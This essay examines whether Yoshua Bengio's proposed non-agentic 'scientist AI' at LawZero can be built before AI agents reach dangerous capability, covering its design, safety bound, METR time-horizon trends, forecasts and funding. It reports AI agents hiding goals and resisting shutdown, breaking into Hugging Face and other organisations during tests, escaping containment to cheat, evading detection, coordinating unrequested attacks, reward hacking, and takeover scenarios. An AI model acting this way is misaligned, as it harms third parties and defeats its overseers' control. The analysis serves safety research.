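# Whether scientist AI can mature before agentic systems reach dangerous capability

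## What scientist AI is and what arriving in time would mean

Scientist AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that would explain data and give probabilities for statements about the world, without goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern neural-network research, set out the idea in 2025 and now develops it at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal. He offers it as an alternative to agents, which plan and act over many steps to reach a goal and are the main focus of the leading AI companies.

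Scientist AI is a response to a worry about where agents get their goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two current training practices, both of which scientist AI would avoid. Models first learn to imitate text by humans, who have goals and sometimes lie to achieve them. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever earns approval or gets results. A capable system that picks up a wrong goal this way has reason to hide it and to resist shutdown, since staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

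Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, reported two criticisms of the plan. One is that it may be less solid in practice than on paper. The other is that leading models advance so fast, and cost so much to match, that scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Settling the second criticism requires a clear definition of "arrive", which depends on what the system consists of.

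### Agents and predictors

Bengio and colleagues (2025) call a system goal-directed if it breaks the symmetry between outcomes by favouring one over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it chooses moves that lead to wins. A weather model that gives a 70% chance of rain is not, because nothing in its training made rain a better result than sunshine. Under this definition, even a simple classifier acquires a faint preference if its designer artificially gives one class twice the weight of another.

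They argue that dangerous agency needs goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances, so removing any one would deal with most kinds of loss of control. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but, being unable to move, has none. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, aims to remove goal-directedness altogether, and limits the affordances to giving a probability.

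They restrict two properties instead of one because each is a matter of degree. Even giving a probability is an act with effects, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. Other people can also put back what the designers took out. For example, a user could write a program that repeatedly asks the predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out each answer and feeds in the results. The whole loop is then an agent, even though the predictor inside it is not. In 2025 the researchers treated this as a danger to guard against, but a guarded version has since become part of the plan.

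### Averaging over theories

The probabilities that scientist AI should give come from the Bayesian posterior. Each theory gets a weight: how well it predicts the data, multiplied by how plausible it was beforehand. The prior plausibility favours short theories, and in the usual form each extra bit of description halves it. To answer a question, one averages the answers of all the theories, according to their weights:

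P(harm | data) = Σ P(harm | theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and are equally short, so each has a weight of 0.5. One gives a proposed action a 0.9 chance of causing harm, and the other gives it 0.1. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A learner that settles on a single theory reports either 0.9 or 0.1, depending on chance details of training. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because either theory alone scores as well as the mixture on the data so far. If the rule is to block any action above 0.2, a learner that settled on the second theory allows this action, even though the average is above the limit.

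Averaging can help even when the weights are unequal. If the alarming theory takes two more bits to write down, its weight drops to 0.2 and the average to 0.26, which is still over the limit. But averaging cannot supply a theory that nobody thought of, and any complex question has far too many theories to add up. A neural network therefore has to learn to approximate the sum, and much of the technical difficulty comes from the gap between its output and the exact posterior.

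### The design as of July 2026

The fullest description is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper that specifies what each part must do and leaves most of the testing for later.

The first part is contextualization, which rewrites the training data. It records direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements as factual observations. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain place and time. When the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the record holds only that the Society wrote it, and the claim itself becomes a hypothesis that the rest of the data makes very improbable. The proposal includes requirements for this step but no finished algorithm, and building a program that can sort humanity's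 written record this way is a large engineering project.

The predictor takes a statement and a context and returns a probability that approximates the posterior. It keeps no memory between queries. It can answer directly or work with the explainer, which proposes relevant hypotheses. The predictor then estimates how probable each hypothesis is, and the system averages over them. For a mathematical conjecture, the explainer might propose a proof sketch, which often allows a firmer answer than a direct guess. In the 2025 version, a "world model" produced the theories and an "inference machine" answered the questions. LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, describes the current explainer as a generator and the predictor as a neutral estimator that checks its output.

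When contextualized data show that someone claimed X, the explainer must include "X is true" among its hypotheses. If forty papers report that a compound lowers blood pressure, one fact about the compound may explain all forty, but so may one early mistake that the others copied. By weighing such explanations, the system learns to estimate truth even in fields where its data contain almost nothing but claims. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to favor facts because they compress the data so well, but they list this as an assumption that a working system would have to confirm.

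The last element, consequence invariance, is a training rule under which the predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and no one may reward it, or choose between versions of it, for what its answers cause. It may still predict consequences, including those of its own answers. Without this rule, selection can produce manipulation that nobody asked for. Suppose a firm releases several price forecasters and keeps the one whose forecasts most often come true. If traders act on the forecasts, the firm may keep the one that pushes the market towards its own numbers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a plain-language statement, makes this rule central to the safety case.

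A toy example in the July paper shows what the rule does and does not prevent. A counter steps left or right along a number line, and the predictor's published forecast shifts the odds of each step. A predictor that satisfies the rule cannot steer the counter towards +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 comes with an equal pull towards −5. It could, however, hold the counter at 0, the one point that stays in place when the line is mirrored. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real situation has, which the paper does not analyse. The theorem also covers only a single training run. If a company picks its next design by how well the last one sold, the consequences of the last one's predictions again influence which predictor gets built.

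### What the safety argument claims

The central result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. "Dangerous" here means that the predictor, even behind a guardrail that withholds risky answers, raises the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers at all. The bound is

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

All possible predictors can be sorted into bands by how far their answers stray from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

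Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because serious harm takes many wrong answers that all serve the same end. Their example is a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to pass 100 harmful replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. As for C, consequence invariance removes any signal that would steer training towards the few dangerous predictors.

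The figure is only an illustration, as the paper notes, and its weakest assumption is that errors are independent. A neural network's errors tend to share causes, so one mistaken notion of what manipulation looks like could bias all 10,000 judgements in the same direction. The theorem does not assume independence, and the paper acknowledges in an appendix that harmful errors can become far less rare if they lie in directions where a network can vary widely with little effect on its training score. The inequality follows in a few lines of algebra once C is finite, but its usefulness depends on the sizes of C and R, neither of which can be computed directly. Experiments could refute a claim that R is small, but they could not certify it on their own.

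The safety argument also assumes that the prior and the dataset are not rigged to produce harm. It further assumes that the exact posterior, behind the same guardrail, is safe over a whole deployment, since many small risks that each pass the check can add up. Readers who doubt the claim about C can rely on a simpler result, that with enough computing power the predictor approaches the posterior and inherits its safety. But that result gives no figure for how much computing power is enough, so it is of little use for estimating dates.

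The argument does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, agents built on top of it, or honest errors from too little data or computing power. A guardrail could therefore pass a dangerous action out of ignorance without contradicting the theorem. The argument also leaves open part of the problem of hidden knowledge, which is information inside the network that never reaches its stated answers. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio defends the narrower claim that a predictor of this kind may withhold knowledge but will not lie.

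### Four stages of maturity

The 2025 plan already allowed for an uncertain deadline. Bengio and colleagues proposed working on quick, weaker measures and slow, stronger ones at the same time, so that the best available protection would be in place whenever dangerous agents appeared. They called this "anytime preparedness". So scientist AI can be mature in one sense years before it is mature in another. The table separates four stages of maturity. Calibration, in the first row, means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen.

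| Stage | What exists once it is reached | Does the July 2026 argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale demonstration | A small model, built to the full design, with more honest and better calibrated answers than an ordinary model of its size | In principle, though so small a model could do little harm anyway |
| Usable guardrail | A predictor accurate and fast enough to screen the actions of agents in real use | Only to a version that developers train from scratch to the full design |
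| Predictor at frontier scale | A predictor with the full design whose knowledge and reasoning match those of the leading models | Yes, if its assumptions hold |
| Safe agent built from the predictor | An agent that does the work people want from agents, with comparable guarantees | No, it needs a further argument |

The guardrail is the stage most likely to come early, because developers can make a first version by adapting an existing language model. That version would offer weaker assurance, because the July argument concerns a predictor that does not start from such a model and inherit its habits of imitation. Under the 2025 proposal, the guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agent it monitors, so one that suffices for this year's agents may fail against agents built two years later.

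A predictor at frontier scale depends on a different premise, that the new training method loses no important capability. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualized data contain all the information in ordinary text and more, so a good enough predictor could in principle do whatever a language model does. They call this an engineering requirement and do not test it.

Bengio publicly added the fourth stage only in 2026. He told Wiblin that his talks had focused on predictors without agency, while "what the world is demanding and building" is agents. He said the step after the guardrail is an agent with the same kind of guarantees. A program would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and also to satisfy a safety goal, and would choose actions based on those estimates. He believes much of the mathematics carries over with a modified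 form of training.

This changed what "mature" means. In 2025, a mature scientist AI was an aid to scientists, a guardrail, and a research tool for building smarter systems safely. The plan now also includes a replacement for agents. That addresses the most obvious commercial objection, that customers want systems that act, but it means scientist AI will take longer to mature. LawZero described agentic extensions as current research when it published the safety case in July 2026.

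The extra stage is hard because of Goodhart's law, which the 2025 paper explains: an imperfect measure stops tracking what it is meant to measure when it is optimized hard enough. Suppose the predictor badly underrates the danger of one plan in a million. A person who asks about a handful of plans will probably never encounter the error, but a program that compares ten million plans and takes the most promising will encounter several, and will tend to pick those plans whenever the error makes them look good. Honest mistakes, which the July theorem sets aside, therefore matter far more in an agent than in an adviser.

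### The comparison

A given stage arrives in time for a given danger if

time to the stage + adoption lag ≤ time to the danger

Adoption lag is the time between when a system first works and when it is used where it matters. In a hypothetical case, if a guardrail is working in two years and companies take another year to install it, it arrives in time for a danger four years away but too late for one two and a half years away. The lag probably differs between stages, because a guardrail can be added to agents that companies already run, whereas a safe agent has to replace them.

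The date of dangerous capability also depends on which danger is meant. Agents may be able to do serious damage in cyberattacks well before they can permanently escape human control. In the April interview, Bengio's most urgent plea to the companies was not to let untrusted AI systems design the next generation of AI, which he thought they were on track to do. If that is the deadline, a guardrail might be ready in time, but a safe agent might arrive years too late.

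## When AI agents become dangerous

Agents will become dangerous in stages. Companies and forecasters watch for at least four thresholds: serious cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, escape from human control, and the automation of AI research. OpenAI says one of its models has already crossed the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. Forecasts for automated research and for AI that outperforms experts in every field range from 2027 to 2050, partly because forecasters define these milestones differently and disagree about how to measure progress.

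### Cyberattacks

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for risky capabilities, reserves that level for systems that can attack well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities.

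Agents had done real damage before OpenAI applied the label. In July 2026 the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

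None of this required an agent that could run a research project or survive on its own. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. But an attacker can fail often, because one success in many attempts may be enough. The first serious cyber incident has already happened, so no stage of scientist AI can arrive before it, though a guardrail could still make later incidents rarer.

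### Weapons and loss of control

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This danger depends less on agency than the others do, because a person can supply the goal and do the laboratory work, and may need only accurate answers. A mature scientist AI could provide those answers too. The July 2026 safety argument does not cover misuse, so scientist AI would need a guardrail against it as much as an agent does.

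Loss of control is the hardest threshold to put a date on because people use the phrase so differently. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in November that he feared that within 3 to 12 months humanity might no longer control its future. An OpenAI employee replied that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the exchange and reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress if nothing changes, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

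METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. This is compatible with the concerns of Lifland and Christiano, who were worried about the successors of those models. Their fears rest largely on AI systems taking over the research that produces the next AI systems, a step Bengio has urged companies not to take. The date when AI research becomes automated therefore matters more than any other for judging whether scientist AI has enough time to mature.

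### How METR measures progress

The best-known evidence on when AI agents will become dangerous is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. If a model solves nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and hardly any that take a week, its horizon is two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

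*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

The horizon's doubling time depends on the period measured. METR's original estimate, for models released since 2019, was about 7 months. In January 2026 it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used much the same evidence, with Daniel Kokotajlo settling on 4 months and Lifland on 4.5. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning and cannot keep doing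 so once it takes up a large share of their computing budgets.

The most recent values are too uncertain to settle the matter. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This requires tasks that the model often fails, and METR is running out of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledges that people finished most of the original tasks in 8 hours or less and that models have nearly exhausted even the expanded set. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5's horizon was 3 hours six months earlier, so the interval implies a doubling time of anywhere from about six weeks to about eight months. For the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements of longer horizons unreliable with its current tasks.

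Longer tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people timed on every task. That would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding task design.

Two statistical checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic timing error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes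 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models passed through most of that easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so part of the growth in those years was easier to achieve than the growth that followed.

### One extrapolation, two dates

A good target for an extrapolation is a system that succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person a year. In April 2026 Kokotajlo used that as his median requirement for an "automated coder", meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the best 80% horizon in early 2026 was about 4 hours, for Mythos Preview. A working year has about 2,000 hours, so the horizon must grow 500-fold, which takes about nine doublings:

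9 × 89 days ≈ 2.2 years, or mid-2028

9 × 7 months ≈ 5.3 years, or mid-2031

The two dates are three years apart, and a doubling time of 4 months gives a date between them, in spring 2029. The starting value matters less. If the starting value of 4 hours is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by about three and a half months at the fast rate and about eight months at the slow one.

The choice of target horizon is a weaker point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They also note strong disagreement about whether the doublings will speed up. If a ten-year task is mostly a series of one-year tasks, a model that can do a one-year task may soon be able to do a ten-year one, and the trend would steepen. If long projects require a kind of judgement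 that short tasks never test, the horizon could keep rising without models getting better at running long projects.

### How agents do on real research

Everyday work at AI companies tests that judgement better, and the results are much less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates how often agents complete real research tasks on their own. In October they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI adds that humans remain central to the work.

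Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used figures of this kind to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated agents. By his calculation, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for ambiguous or impossible assignments. Estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google one. Specialists may work up to ten times as fast as the general programmers METR timed, but that could explain only part of the gap.

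METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes real work hard. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a program can score all of them automatically, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. He also objects that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so reinforcement learning works well.

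METR has begun to test judgement directly. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements to longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An automated researcher would need this kind of judgement to choose which experiments are worth running.

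Naam's case is stronger on how capable agents are now than on how fast they are improving. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they did better than that on tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could handle at that modest success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at an 80% success rate between June and October. Both can be true if agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming dependable. An automated research department needs dependable agents, because one unnoticed error early in a project can waste all the work that follows.

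### Whether AI research feeds on itself

AI could speed up its own development long before it can do all of the work itself. The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and saw test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

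The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

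Outsiders have good reason to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision by saying that publishing the causes of the speedup could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The published estimate also depends on the method, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses and dropping to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Naam thinks much of Anthropic's visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

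Even a real doubling in the pace of research would not prove that each speedup leads to another. If AI doubled the pace once and it stayed there, six years of progress at the old rate would take three years. If the pace doubled again after a year, the same progress would take two years, and further doublings would bring later advances sooner. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident. Most of the speedup so far came from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

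Anthropic's threshold for this danger is AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) In August, Anthropic said its models had not reached the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it complained that the public risk report understated the acceleration.

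Evidence since then points the same way. Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by thezvi. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report as showing that Anthropic had already passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own assessment. According to *2027*, a personal blog by therandomarchivist, OpenAI rated Astra 6.2 "High" for AI self-improvement in November. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI compares that level to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, which is still far from replacing the researchers.

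### What the forecasts predict

The METR report changed some forecasts abruptly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been around 2030. OpenAI's target for an AI researcher is March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Two older forecasts, one from users of the forecasting website Metaculus and one from a panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, give much later dates.

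| Source | Milestone | Date given | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | September 2026 |
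| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median, if it comes before 2100) | April–May 2026 |

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. The Metaculus milestone includes a robotics test, assembling a model car, which an AI that automates research would not have to pass. Metaculus's forecast for a simpler milestone, "weakly general AI", was August 2028. But the AI Futures Project's second milestone is at least as demanding as the expert panel's, so the gap of more than twenty years between those two forecasts is a real disagreement. The panel answered about six months before METR published its findings on Anthropic, so it could not take them into account.

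Lifland and colleagues reach their dates in several ways. Extending recent progress in research taste, the skill of choosing promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they assume AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is how they interpret METR's findings. It gives a later date if they also assume the speedup was only 1.2 times in May, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 since then would be slower than the model usually predicts.

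These methods do not independently confirm one another, because several rely on the same few measurements from Anthropic. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, and AI still causes 80% of it, AI's contribution today is only about 1.2 times. The February 2027 date would then lose its basis. The group's own record is another reason for caution. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid AI development. The group later revised this to about 75%. By November they believed that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the probability of a speedup this large by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. The model's forecast of progress may have been too slow, or METR's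 estimate may be too high. The blogger thezvi considers a 2027 arrival quite possible but puts its probability below 50%.

OpenAI's task figures can help check the 2027 forecast before the year is out. To do without human researchers, a company would need agents that complete most day-long assignments unaided and can tell which assignments are worth doing. If agents still fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks in mid-2027, as they did in October 2026, a superhuman AI researcher that year will look very unlikely, and there will be more time to develop a predictor built for safety.

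## LawZero's development plan and how long its stages may take

LawZero has published no dates for most stages of scientist AI, but its 2025 research plan, Bengio's few remarks about timing since then, and what the organisation can afford suggest a rough schedule. A small demonstration and a guardrail adapted from an existing model could each come in 2027 or 2028. A predictor at frontier scale is unlikely before 2029, because it would cost billions of dollars that LawZero does not have.

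### A plan without a fixed deadline

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues called for "anytime preparedness", which combined two projects. In the short term, they would build a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model (training it further on new material). In the long term, they would train a new predictor from scratch, partly on synthetic examples from the world model, to approximate the Bayesian posterior.

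If work on the long-term predictor started only once the guardrail was finished, any delay to the guardrail would also delay the predictor. Running both projects in parallel avoids this but divides a small organisation's staff, so 30 people become two teams of 15. The best split depends on when dangerous agents are likely to arrive. If they arrive within a year, the predictor team will have nothing ready to use, but if they take ten years, the guardrail team will have spent part of that time on a guardrail that something better has since replaced.

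In April 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he wanted an "anytime answer", with stronger guarantees the more time LawZero had. The first version could be rough and might not meet every condition the mathematics requires. He also hoped that an early guardrail would reduce the risk from existing agents, giving LawZero more time for the more ambitious work. But the guardrail would not stop companies from training agents too capable for it to screen.

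### Two experimental tracks

By then the plan had become two sets of experiments. In one, LawZero would train small models from scratch on contextualized data, each with fewer than about 10 billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). It would compare each with an ordinary open-weight model of the same size, trained on the same data, to see whether the new model was more honest and just as capable. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model, which is cheaper than training one of that size from scratch but loses the mathematical guarantee.

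The small models would test whether the full design works, but they would give little idea of how it performs at scale. The fine-tuned model could be useful much sooner, but it would be harder to tell how much of its success came from the new method. Bengio hopes the combined results will persuade companies, governments or philanthropists to pay for a full-scale model, so the schedule includes a fundraising step that LawZero does not control.

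Computing costs should not hold up the small models. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, the word or word fragment that a language model processes. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × 8 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 10²³ operations

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 70,000 hours for this run, but many chips can share the work. At an assumed rent of US$3 an hour per chip, the run would cost about US$200,000, and training on 15 trillion tokens would cost about US$1.5 million. LawZero can afford many attempts at these prices, so progress depends mainly on how soon its engineers have suitable data and a training method worth trying.

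Bengio has given only loose dates for LawZero's plan. He told 80,000 Hours that the approach would not take a decade, and that LawZero needed to speed up its engineering "in the coming year or two". The year or two refers to the engineering work, so it does not commit LawZero to a finished system by 2028. He came closest to a deadline when Wiblin asked whether LawZero could train a rough version within a couple of months, or at least within a year. Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan, which implies a first model by about April 2027.

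Wiblin compared such a model to GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which performed badly but attracted many people to the field. OpenAI took almost five years to get from GPT-1 to GPT-4. LawZero may be able to move faster, since it can reuse much of what developers learned in those years. Even so, a useful model could come years after a rough first one.

### What LawZero has built so far

The theory has kept to schedule. In April Bengio said a paper with the mathematical argument was on its way, and he and his colleagues published it in July. The engineering is much less advanced. The paper leaves for future work an algorithm for contextualization, an efficient way to approximate the posterior, tests of whether contextualization works, and a safety case for agents built on the predictor. The safety case can wait, but LawZero needs at least a basic version of the algorithm and the approximation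 before it can train even a small model to the full design.

LawZero had begun some fine-tuning experiments by April. Bengio said that most of the open-weight models it tried did worse on standard benchmarks after even a little fine-tuning of any kind. He suspected that their developers had trained them too closely to the tests. A lower score after LawZero's fine-tuning would therefore not prove that its method makes models less capable. To find out, LawZero would need new tests, or a second copy of the model given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning for comparison.

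News coverage since July has not reported a trained scientist AI, a new benchmark or a dated roadmap.

### The change of programme in November 2026

In a November interview, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), Bengio said that LawZero had changed its research programme to pursue shorter-term goals that could make a difference earlier. He said he now expected things to go wrong sooner than he had before the Hugging Face attack. The cyber abilities of Claude Mythos had already brought his estimate forward. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he had described agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated attacks that nobody had asked for.

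LawZero now wants to show that a different way of training AI can avoid reward hacking, in which a system cheats to get a high score instead of doing what people asked. Bengio gave no date or milestone for this. It may require more than finishing the guardrail early, because a predictor that only gives probabilities has few opportunities to cheat in the way agents have. A convincing demonstration may therefore need a small agent, in which case LawZero would bring forward some work on the last stage, the safe agent.

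Unless LawZero grows, people working on quick demonstrations will have less time for the frontier-scale predictor. Focusing on demonstrations makes sense if companies automate AI research in 2027 or 2028, because the larger predictor would almost certainly arrive too late. If dangerous systems are ten years away, this focus could delay the stronger protection that the larger predictor would offer, for little benefit. But a successful early demonstration would help in either case, since LawZero needs one to raise the money for a larger model.

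### Staff and money

LawZero had roughly 30 staff in early 2026. Ten of the July paper's 16 authors list LawZero as an affiliation, so the theory alone occupied a large part of the organisation. In April, Bengio said he needed more researchers, research engineers and computing power to build the system.

Bengio put LawZero's philanthropic funding at about US$35 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) gives a similar figure of $40 million for the launch in June 2025. Bengio expected government funding to bring the total into the hundreds of millions, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million, a little over US$200 million. The money will take time to have an effect, because LawZero has to hire people and secure computing power before it can run larger experiments.

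Bengio thinks that hundreds of millions of dollars are enough for a proof of concept but that a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions. He does not expect LawZero to build one alone.

The cost of a guardrail is less clear. Bengio said in April that it needs less compute than an agent because it specialises in predicting harm. Later in the same interview, he warned that an agent might find loopholes in a less intelligent monitor. He also broadly accepted Wiblin's estimate that an equally capable monitor would double total compute costs. If a specialised predictor is good enough, LawZero can probably afford a useful guardrail. If the guardrail has to match the agent in general ability, it will cost about as much as a frontier-scale predictor and take about as long to build.

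### How a compute gap becomes a delay

A shortage of compute can be expressed in years. Suppose the leading companies multiply the compute they use for training by g each year, and another developer has only 1/k as much as they do. That developer has as much compute as the leaders had some years ago, and the number of years is

lag = ln(k) / ln(g)

If the leaders have ten times as much compute and increase it fivefold each year, the lag is ln(10) / ln(5), or about 1.4 years. If the smaller developer's compute only triples each year, the tenfold gap becomes 46-fold after three years, and the lag rises to 2.4 years.

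LawZero's own gap is probably wider. Bengio did not say how many billions a full-scale model would cost, so the US$3 billion used here is an assumption. Half of LawZero's original US$35 million, spent on a single training run, would cover about 1/170 of that. If LawZero pays the same price for compute as the leaders, who use five times as much each year, it would be 3.2 years behind them. With half of US$200 million, the gap would be 30-fold and the lag 2.1 years. Almost six times as much money would therefore shorten the lag by only about 13 months.

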